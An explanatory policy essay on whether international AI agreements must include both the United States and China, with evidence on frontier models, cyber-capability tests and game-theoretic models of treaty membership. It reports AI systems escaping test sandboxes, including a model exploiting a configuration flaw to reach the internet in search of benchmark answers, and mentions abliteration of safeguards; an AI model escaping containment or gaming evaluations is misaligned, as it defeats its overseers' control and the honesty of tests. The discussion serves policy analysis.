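# Major powers in international AI agreements, and whether narrow joint projects can build cooperation

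## The states, the kinds of agreement and the two questions

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) set out how governments, and sometimes companies, will build, test or restrain AI systems. In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first summit on AI safety and adopted the Bletchley Declaration, which describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". For example, a company in one country could release a model that a criminal in a second country uses to break into computers in a third, whose government has no authority over the company or the criminal.

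Governments and experts disagree about who has to take part in international AI agreements and what the partners should do first. Both disagreements depend on who builds the most capable models.

### Who can build frontier models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents that developers build on them (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Because the frontier moves as models improve, the Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines it by capability and sets no threshold of size or computing power.

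Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, use a checkable threshold from a 2025 Californian law, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. On that test, only the United States and China host frontier developers. France and Canada come closest. Their developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates of their computing power put both below the threshold. Schwab and colleagues use "AI middle power" for a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but still has influence, as a large market or because its neighbours copy its rules.

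Counts of models also put the United States and China far ahead of everyone else, though which of the two comes first depends on what is counted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable American models for 2025, 30 Chinese, 5 South Korean, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, counts 164 frontier models for the same year and puts China first, with 79 to America's 68. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about ninety per cent and calls them the "producer states".

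The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months. The newest estimate covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Chinese developers publish many of their strongest models this way, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that score 93 days earlier, and by December its successor scored 368.

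The 93-day lag depends on release dates. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day in the 29 days since. It will keep growing until another open model beats Kimi's score. The figure also covers only publicly available models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Earlier estimates mostly run longer. Two come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Government bodies like these, which test advanced models, are usually called AI safety institutes, whatever their official titles. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking tasks, on which the leading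 open models performed about as well as closed models four to seven months older. Through most of 2025, that lag had been six to ten months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models, estimates an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. Its estimate for Chinese models since 2023 averages seven months and ranges from four to fourteen. A fair reading is that the gap is three to eight months, depending on the model and the tests, and that it was narrowing for a while.

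It may now widen. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese company Z.ai is behind schedule with its next flagship model. One cause is that American companies have become better at blocking distillation, the training of one model on the answers of a stronger one. A US rule in force since 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. If Moonshot loses that computing power altogether, it expects a year or more between major releases, instead of six months.

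In a LessWrong post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object to measuring the gap in months, at least for anyone considering an American slowdown. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If the American part is large, Chinese developers would slow down when American ones did, and a lag of 93 days would not close in 93 days. They think distillation plausibly matters a good deal. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how large each part is, which a government would want to know when deciding whether to hold its companies back.

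### Why companies matter as well as governments

Governments sign AI agreements, but the leading models belong to companies. By Stanford HAI's count, industry produced 87 of 2025's notable models and academia, working alone, produced one. Companies also have most of the knowledge about these models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest systems. A government that makes a promise about frontier models is therefore promising on behalf of firms. Verification, which means checking that the promise is true, requires information that only those firms have.

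*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while in China dozens of companies produce competitive models. One of them is Meituan, a food-delivery firm, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Gul's subject is commercial rivalry, but the difference also matters for agreements. The US government could reach most of its country's frontier developers by contacting three companies, while the Chinese government would have to contact more, including new ones each year. Gul probably overstates the contrast a little, because the dozens of Chinese companies include some that excel in one category, such as ByteDance with its video generator, and fewer compete with the best general-purpose models.

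The two kinds of power combined in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The state had the legal authority to issue the order, but the order's effect depended on what one company's systems could do at short notice.

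### From joint statement to treaty

Agreements on AI differ in how tightly they bind. A rough scale, from loosest to tightest, has four steps:

- A joint statement records views or aims that governments share, as the Bletchley Declaration does.
- In a voluntary commitment a party promises particular conduct, with only its reputation at stake. The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, wrote a code of conduct of this sort in its Hiroshima Process of 2023, for developers of the most advanced systems to follow if they choose.
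- A technical arrangement sets bodies to work on a defined task. UK AISI and CAISI, for instance, tested Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 together in July 2026.
- A binding treaty creates duties in international law for the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in 2024.

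Legal force is a poor guide to how much governments learn from an agreement or how much it changes. The Kimi K3 test created no binding obligations, but it gave both governments useful information. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was well short of the strongest American ones at hacking and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A treaty can be binding but vague, and so can domestic law. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 per cent of the provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI.

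States can also participate to different degrees. A state can attend talks, sign an agreement, ratify it, comply with it, and let others check that it complies. "Participation" can mean any of these, so a reader who learns only that a country participates in an agreement still doesn't know which of them it has done.

A different distinction concerns how the partners work. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use "coordination" for parties that acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and then pursue them independently and in parallel. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses and left each government to act on it alone. "Collaboration" is the joint pursuit of a shared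 goal, and their example is a research and testing exercise that the American and British AI safety institutes carried out together. "Cooperation" covers both. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that scholars have not settled on these meanings, but the terms are useful because they describe how partners work, regardless of whether their agreement is legally binding. A treaty may require only coordination, with each state regulating its own companies, while two laboratories can collaborate closely without a treaty.

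### What a model evaluation is

Much of the collaboration that governments have tried or proposed is model evaluation, which means testing an AI model to find out what it can do, including what harm it could help someone cause. For example, suppose two institutes want to know how well a model plans train journeys. They write two hundred requests, work out which answers would be acceptable, give the model the requests, and count the itineraries that would get the traveller there on time.

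The score depends on choices that look minor. A model that can consult a live timetable will score higher than the same model working from memory, and a model with five tries at each request will score higher than one with a single try. If one institute allows five tries and the other allows one, they will report different scores for the same model even if neither makes a mistake. They have to agree on the method before they can compare scores.

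Tests for misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, follow the same steps, but testers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. When UK AISI and CAISI compared closed American models with Kimi K3, they disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. The American models they tested were therefore more capable, or at least less likely to refuse requests, than the versions the public uses. The two bodies ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how its developer hosted it, which left a wider margin of error around its overall rating.

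Some experts on the Chinese side are also interested in common methods. The first recommendation in the World Internet Conference's report is to coordinate safety evaluations across countries so that the evidence can be compared. The contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, and one of the three leaders of the programme behind the report works at the University of Cambridge. According to the report, the text does not represent any country's position, so it is stronger evidence of what experts in and around Chinese companies will publicly support than of what the government thinks.

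### Two separate questions

The first question is whether an agreement on the risks of advanced AI must include every leading AI state, above all the United States and China, to be worth having. The second is whether rival states should start with a narrow joint project or a broad framework. A narrow joint project is cooperation on one bounded technical task with a defined output, such as a test method or a procedure for warning each other of accidents. A broad framework covers many AI issues at once, usually through general principles or a new institution.

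People tend to run the two together, as if "narrow" meant "among friends" and "broad" meant "everyone". Real agreements fill all four combinations.

| | The United States and China both take part | At least one of them stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow subject** | US-China agreement of November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Joint British and American test of Kimi K3, July 2026 |
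| **Broad subject** | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, 2024 |

The right-hand column leaves China out in two different ways. The Kimi K3 test was of a Chinese model, but no Chinese institute was a partner. The Council of Europe invited outsiders to help write its convention, but none of the eleven non-member states that negotiated it was from continental East Asia, according to Schwab and colleagues.

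The nuclear agreement fits its cell less well than the others fit theirs. Its subject is narrow, but each government keeps the promise by itself, with no shared technical work, so it is coordination in Bucknall and colleagues' terms. As an example of rivals collaborating on a bounded technical task, they cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together during the Cold War on methods for verifying nuclear limits.

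Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone may believe that nothing works without China and still want a broad treaty from the start, while someone who favours narrow tests may be content to run them among allies for years. The columns depend on who counts as a leading state. If a French or Canadian developer reached the frontier next year, the Bletchley Declaration would stay in the left-hand column because France and Canada both endorsed it, but the nuclear agreement would move from the left-hand column to the right because it has only two parties.

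## The argument that every leading AI state must be included

People in both China and the West argue that an agreement on the risks of advanced AI is worth little unless the United States and China both join it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Serious harm from advanced AI can fall outside the state where a developer built the system.
2. The state that suffers the harm cannot prevent it by its own measures.
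3. States that host frontier developers can prevent it at the source.
4. If some of those states restrain their developers and another capable state does not, the harm happens anyway.

If all four are true, an agreement to prevent such harm has to include every state that hosts frontier developers.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) contains the first two premises almost word for word: single countries' rules "struggle to impose effective constraints", yet "no nation can remain unaffected". Its mostly Chinese writing group draws a wider conclusion than the one above, calling for a global framework centred on the United Nations. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, concentrates on the two leading powers.

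*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for official talks between the American and Chinese governments. MacCarthy teaches at Georgetown University and Schonander is a former American diplomat. They think including China is in America's own interest. They consider Chinese open models riskier than American ones, and cite a test in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was less reliable at refusing requests for help making biological weapons.

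Chinese advocates would also gain from looser export controls. The World Internet Conference's 2025 report also objects to these controls and to "technological blockades", and Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before talks. An American sceptic could suspect that some of the pressure for inclusion is meant to get the chip controls lifted. That may be so, but the motive doesn't affect whether the argument's premises are true.

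A better test is to consider specific ways that harm can cross borders. Criminals or terrorists can misuse an openly released model, an AI system can escape its developer's control, a government can mistake an AI failure for an attack, and competition can push developers to skip safety work. The premises are much more plausible for some of these than for others.

### Misuse of an openly released model

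Hacking is the best-documented kind of misuse, because testers can measure how good a model is at it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at breaking into computers. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025.

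The other test, The Last Ones, simulated an attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed every step in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the test in six of ten attempts a month later. These networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

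Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks and to chain those together from start to finish.

Anthropic could hold Mythos Preview back because the model is closed. Hadley (2026), who runs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model keeps control after release. The developer can change the model, limit access to it, take it off the market and monitor how customers use it. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can do none of this. Users can also edit the weights until the model stops refusing requests, a technique called abliteration.

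Anthropic's restraint gained about seven months. In the joint test that CAISI and UK AISI ran in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps of The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has caught up with the American models of the early summer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares it with Claude Mythos 5, which followed Mythos Preview in June. The two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones, though neither finished AISI's hardest simulation.

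No open-weight model had reached that level before. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 211 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 148 days after it released Mythos 5. Anyone in any country who can pay for the servers to run nearly three trillion parameters can now use the model. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, because an American company held back and the ability still became public when a Chinese company held back less.

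The first premise is easy to accept for hacking, though statistics can make it look weaker than it is. The World Internet Conference's 2025 report cites the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024, whether or not they involved AI. Only 322 of them, about 3 per cent, affected several member states, but this smaller figure leaves out the more common case of an attacker in one country and a victim in another.

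Harm to one country can also affect others through trade. MacCarthy and Schonander repeat a point by the scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects similar to those of the COVID pandemic. So even an American government that cared only about Americans would have a reason to keep criminals from using American models against Chinese factories.

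Moonshot has also, in effect, tested whether a developer can prevent harm by limiting what a model learns. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and from the environments in which the model learned by trial and reward, but kept general coding skills. The company says it does not want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

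Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version solved 81 per cent, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent. The new training added about 57 points, and the cuts removed fewer than 10 of those, about one-sixth.

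This is probably because hacking draws on the same abilities as ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro is very good at programming, scoring 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. A developer can leave out training on hacking, but it can't easily leave out the programming skill that a good hacker needs. Keeping the weights private would work better, but Moonshot points out that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software.

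Governments can require more than companies do voluntarily. Baptista reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. So the Chinese government is willing to consider controlling such technology at its source without an international agreement. The draft's effect on open models would depend on whether publishing weights counts as exporting them.

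### Defence at home and the value of a lead

The second premise, that a state cannot protect itself, is more doubtful. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want societies to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their essay announces a research organisation and is about how societies adapt to AI, so applying it to treaties extends their view. But if they are right, a state could secure its own networks and worry less about which other states have signed an agreement.

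Some of the evidence from Mythos Preview supports them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an effort to use the model to help secure the world's most critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tracks the number of serious vulnerabilities found at 21 notable organisations, which was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

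Part of that jump may come from spending, since the project included up to $100 million in usage credits, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used code library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. That result is more encouraging for defenders, because an attacker's model may find very little in software this heavily audited.

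Most software gets far less attention than that. A fix also protects only the people who install it, and small hospitals and town councils are often slow to install it. Epoch AI concluded in June that if Mythos-level abilities became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. An open model with roughly those abilities has been available since November.

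Biological weapons are even harder to defend against at home, because a vaccine for a new pathogen takes months to develop and distribute. MacCarthy and Schonander list both these weapons and cyberattacks as subjects on which the two powers should seek common ground. The second premise is too strong for a rich state facing hackers, but it is about right for a poor state, or for any state facing an engineered disease.

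A critic of inclusion could also argue that the United States doesn't need China's agreement, because American companies can stay ahead and use their strongest models to repair software before anyone else has models as good. Project Glasswing put this idea into practice. AISI also treats the lag between closed and open models as useful warning, and its latest results suggest that the gap in hacking ability has broadly held at four to seven months.

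A model four to seven months behind the frontier is close enough to be dangerous. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that models' hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, and the spring's models beat that rate. AISI measures this ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. At the estimated rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks between a third and just over half as long as the best model can.

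A lead over rivals is most useful for work that can be finished, such as fixing a known list of flaws, and less useful against a danger that returns with each new generation of models. People who argue for relying on a lead also accept that the effect of one country's restraint is temporary, since they expect rivals to reach the same ability within months. They disagree only about whether the delay is long enough to prepare.

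### A system that escapes its developer's control

In two incidents in 2026, AI systems escaped their test environments. Xiao describes an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The people who contained it had help from an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In the second incident, in Britain, OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 exploited a configuration flaw in its test environment to reach the internet, without causing direct harm. According to Constantin, it was looking for the answers to a benchmark.

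Both cases give the argument less support than they seem to. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, and the only foreign element in that escape was a Chinese model that helped to end it. In the British case, the model came from China, but the faulty configuration was in the test environment. A correct set-up in Britain would have prevented the escape, but no promise by the Chinese government would have.

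A more serious escape, in which an agent copied itself onto servers in several countries, would fit the premises better. Each country could clean its own servers, but the developer would know most about the agent and how to stop it. Other governments would need that information quickly, but when the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries in its 2026 report, it found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

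Restraint by one state helps here even if another stays out. Suppose, with invented figures, that laboratories in each of two countries have a 10 per cent chance per year of a serious escape. The chance of at least one escape in a year is then 19 per cent. If only one country cuts its own risk to 1 per cent, that chance falls to about 11 per cent. If both do, it falls to about 2 per cent.

One country acting alone thus removes nearly half of the danger. Whether that is enough depends on how bad an escape could be. A remaining risk of 11 per cent may be tolerable if the worst result is a few days of disruption, but not if a single escape could do lasting harm everywhere. Almost all of that remaining risk comes from the country outside the agreement. People who disagree about the need to include China are often disagreeing about how much harm an escape could do. There isn't yet enough evidence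 to settle this. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report describes the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks as "insufficiently understood".

### A failure that looks like an attack

An accident could also do damage by provoking a reaction. Xiao worries that a government could mistake a false warning, or a cyber operation that an AI system began against it without orders, for deliberate hostility. The government might have little time to find out the truth, and it could retaliate.

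A mild version of the problem may already have occurred. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned internal use of the model. From outside, it can be hard to tell a backdoor, which someone leaves on purpose, from an accidental flaw. Governments that distrust each other are likely to assume the flaw was deliberate.

A state can partly address this alone, for example by requiring a person to check an alarm before anyone responds. But only the other side knows for certain whether it meant to attack. Xiao therefore suggests that the two governments begin with emergency contact points between agencies. These are a simple form of incident channel, an agreed line through which one government warns another of a serious AI incident.

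The fourth premise fails on this route. A communication line between Washington and Beijing would be useful even if Moscow refused to have one, because the two could still talk. A line has to include both sides of a hostile relationship, whoever built the AI system, and those sides need not be leading AI states. India and Pakistan host no frontier developers, but both have nuclear weapons, and a misreading between them could be as dangerous as one between the United States and China.

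### Pressure to skip safety work

Competition can make every system less safe even without an accident. Suppose an American company considers adding two months of safety tests before each release. By Raschka's measure, the best closed model led the best open Chinese model by 93 days in early December, so the tests would use up about two-thirds of that lead. The company might decide to test less, and its Chinese rivals could reason the same way about the Americans. Such decisions are hard to document because a company that cuts its tests short has little reason to announce it.

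Some safety work doesn't weaken a company's competitive position. Moonshot removed the hacking material and still released a model that beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by more than seven points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A developer can take precautions like this without a treaty, whatever its rivals do. Competitive pressure matters for precautions that would put a developer at a disadvantage, such as delaying a model for months or never publishing its weights.

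Much of the competition is also between companies in the same country. While Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which according to Epoch AI was very close to an early version of Mythos in hacking ability. Moonshot competes with DeepSeek, another Chinese company that publishes its model weights. A government can deal with domestic competition by holding all its companies to the same rule.

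A government cannot make foreign companies follow its rules. A state outside an agreement can free-ride, benefiting from the members' restraint while its own companies catch up. The fourth premise is therefore fairly strong for burdensome precautions. An American rule that delayed American companies by half a year would be hard to keep if Chinese companies overtook them in that time, and Chinese officials would have the same problem with a rule of their own.

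### Weakest links, sums and best shots

One absent state can ruin some joint efforts and hardly affect others, depending on how the participants' contributions combine. In a 1983 article, *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a round island where each resident owns one slice and builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. In a storm the sea comes in over the lowest section, so the resident who builds the lowest wall determines how safe everyone is. Other public goods depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, or on the single best effort.

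Scott Barrett applied the distinction to states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). The table uses his examples and adds invented figures for three states, two contributing 5 units of effort each and the third contributing 1.

| The good depends on | Barrett's example | Total when the third state contributes 1 | Total when it contributes 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest contributor (the minimum) | Eradicating smallpox | 1 | 5 |
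| All contributions together (the sum) | Slowing climate change | 11 | 15 |
| The single best contributor (the maximum) | Deflecting an asteroid | 5 | 5 |

Including the reluctant state multiplies the total by five when the good depends on the weakest contributor, raises it by about a third when contributions add up, and leaves it unchanged when one good effort is enough.

Restraint over open models depends on the least restrained developer, because an attacker can choose the most dangerous model that anyone has released. Constantin reports that Moonshot found DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent of the hacking tasks in its test. Moonshot's own K3.1 Pro would have solved 90.5 per cent, but Moonshot cut its hacking ability, which lowered its score by 9.5 points and left DeepSeek's as the best open model on the test. An attacker willing to switch models therefore lost only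 4.8 points.

Both companies are Chinese, so the Chinese government could have closed that gap alone. Nobody has that power between countries, which is where the case for including every capable state is strongest. An incident channel also depends on its weakest contributor, since it fails if either side doesn't answer, but it needs only two members.

Knowledge about accidents is closer to a sum, because every report of a failure helps other developers avoid it. A pool of reports is therefore useful even with members missing. Stanford HAI's national figures for 2025 add up to 89 notable models. If every country except China shared reports, the pool would cover 59 of them, or about two-thirds. Missing China's reports would be a real loss, since Chinese developers make many of the strongest open models, but the other countries would still learn a good deal. Efforts to prevent escapes add up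 in much the same way, as long as no single escape is catastrophic.

The benefit of defensive tools depends mostly on the best contributor. One company in one country built Mythos Preview, and the partners in Project Glasswing used it to find flaws in software used worldwide. When Mozilla, one of those partners, fixes Firefox, a user in Shanghai who installs the update gets the same protection as one in Chicago, and nobody has to negotiate with China first. The argument for including every leading state is weak here, and waiting for them all to join would only delay the benefit.

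A country that can build a tool may still be unwilling to share it. The American order of June 2026 cut foreign users off from Anthropic's two strongest models without warning, which shows that a country relying on another's best effort can suddenly lose access to it. The benefit also depends on how many people install the repairs, so it is still partly a sum of many contributions. An agreement could help with access and distribution without including every leading state.

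### Which states count as leading

The conclusion refers to "all" the leading states, and a critic can object that this group has no clear boundary. By the Californian threshold that Schwab and colleagues use, it has two members, and a single large training run in France or Canada could add a third. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to danger. The World Internet Conference observes in its 2026 report that what counts as frontier AI shifts with the tools and permissions people give a model, and that risk depends on specialised abilities as well as size. For example, a weaker model with good hacking tools may be more dangerous than a stronger one without them.

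The objection is right that any fixed list would go out of date, but negotiators could still draw a line if they defined membership by the harm in question. For example, a duty on open release could apply to any state whose developers are about to publish a model that passes a certain hacking test. In late 2026 such a rule would mainly concern the United States and China. If a French developer's model passed the test next year, France would take on the same duty without a new negotiation. The states would have to agree on the test and on who runs it.

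A harder problem is that the number of states that matter grows over time. While only Anthropic had a model of Mythos's ability, a decision in one country could control who used it. Now that Moonshot has published the weights of K3.1 Pro, a developer anywhere can train the model further and try to put back the hacking material that Moonshot took out. The United States and China can't undo that release, even if they agree completely. They could still decide together how to treat the next level of ability before anyone publishes a model that has it. For models that are already public, countries will have to rely on the kind of resilience that Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

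## What makes states join an agreement and stay in it

An agreement that needs every capable state may still fail to attract them. No world government can make a state sign a treaty, and a state that signs can usually leave. An agreement therefore lasts only if its members do better inside it than outside, given how the others would react to a departure. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models how many countries would join one.

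That article is about shared environmental problems such as pollution, but its logic applies to any precaution that burdens one state and helps all of them. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a version of the argument that needs only arithmetic.

### Ten states that would all gain

In a simple example, ten identical states can each restrain their AI developers or leave them alone. (The figures in this and later examples are illustrative, not measured.) When a state restrains its developers, it loses 5 and every state, including itself, gains 2. If only one state does this, it ends up 3 worse off, but the ten gains add up to 20, so the world as a whole is 15 better off.

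| States that restrain | Each of them gets | Each other state gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 15 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 45 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 60 |
| 10 | 15 | – | 150 |

Barrett assumes that the members of an agreement jointly choose whatever is best for the group, while each outsider acts in its own interest. An outsider never restrains itself, because it would give up 5 to gain 2. Two members wouldn't restrain themselves either, since each would end up at −1 instead of the 0 it would get by doing nothing. Three members would, because each would end up at 1.

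The group of three is stable because it would collapse if any member left. The remaining two would each get −1 if they kept restraining, so they would stop, and the state that left would drop from 1 to 0. A fourth state won't join, because it gets 6 outside the group and would get only 3 inside. For the same reason, any member of a group of four would gain by leaving. So three states restrain and seven free-ride, and total welfare is 45, compared with 150 if all ten took part.

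In this version of the model, the stable number is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit. Here that number is three, because 5 divided by 2 is 2.5.

Barrett's result depends mostly on the assumption that the group cannot make threats it would want to withdraw when the time came. Without this assumption, all ten states could cooperate by signing and threatening to stop restraining if anyone left, because nobody would leave if governments believed the threat. But after one departure, the other nine would each get 13 by continuing to restrain and 0 by stopping, so they would probably meet and agree to continue.

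In the model, agreements attract the most members when there is least to gain. Suppose each state that restrains itself still loses 5 but gives every state, including itself, only 0.6. The stable group then has nine members, because each member of a group of eight would get back 4.8, less than the 5 it loses, while each member of a group of nine gets back 5.4. But even if all ten states restrained themselves, each would be only 1 better off, for a total gain of 10 instead of 150. A long list of signatories may therefore mean that a treaty demands little.

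How many countries join depends on the shape of the costs and benefits. In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, Barrett models ten countries that each choose how much pollution to cut, with each further cut costing more than the last. Again, three countries join. Their agreement raises total welfare from 38,000 to 57,200, whereas full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. With other cost and benefit curves, the number that join ranges from none to all.

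Repeated dealings can help, because a country that cheats this year may lose the others' cooperation next year. One kind of cost curve supported no agreement in the one-off version of the model, but with repetition, between 67 and 102 countries could cooperate fully, depending on the costs and benefits, according to Barrett's figures in the FAO report. Even then, only small groups can sustain cooperation when the gains from it are large. Other economists have found large stable groups under different assumptions, for example when one country's departure delays a long-term agreement at great cost to everyone. So the model doesn't prove that big agreements must fail, but a supporter of one should be able to explain why a state wouldn't let the others do the work.

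### Three rivals

The number of states that can build frontier models is closer to three than to ten. Suppose there are exactly three, and each time one restrains itself, it loses 6 units but each of the three, including itself, gains 4. A state that restrains itself alone ends up at −2. If two do so, each gains 8 and loses 6, for a net gain of 2. The third gains 8 without restraining itself and would net only 6 if it joined, so it stays out. The three states then gain a total of 12, compared with 18 if all three restrained themselves.

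Barrett's model leaves out rivalry. A state that stays outside a pollution treaty is a nuisance to the members, but one that stays outside an AI agreement and keeps building stronger AI could also take the members' customers or gain a military advantage over them. To add rivalry to the model, suppose each member loses 3 whenever a capable state stays outside.

| States that restrain | Each member without rivalry | Each member with rivalry | A state outside |
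|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | – |

With rivalry included, an agreement between only two of the states collapses, because each would end up at −1 and could get 0 by giving up. This makes the agreement among all three stable. If one state left, the other two would do better to stop, and the state that left would fall from 6 to 0.

This result is more hopeful than Barrett's, and it supports including every leading state. But it requires the loss from rivalry to be greater than 2. Otherwise, the pair will accept the loss and the third state will keep free-riding. The states must also expect each other to join. If each thinks the others will stay out, all three can remain at 0 indefinitely.

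The other two must also notice when a state leaves, and respond. A state that secretly stopped restraining itself would get 8 while the others kept to the agreement, compared with 6 for keeping its word. Detection doesn't have to be immediate, because if the others found out after three months and stopped restraining themselves too, the cheater would average 2 over the year. It would gain by cheating over that year only if it stayed hidden for more than nine months. But this assumes that a cheater goes back to 0 once the others respond. If a few months of secret work could give a state a lead that its rivals never closed, they would have to detect cheating much sooner. People who expect AI progress to speed itself up have reason to worry about this.

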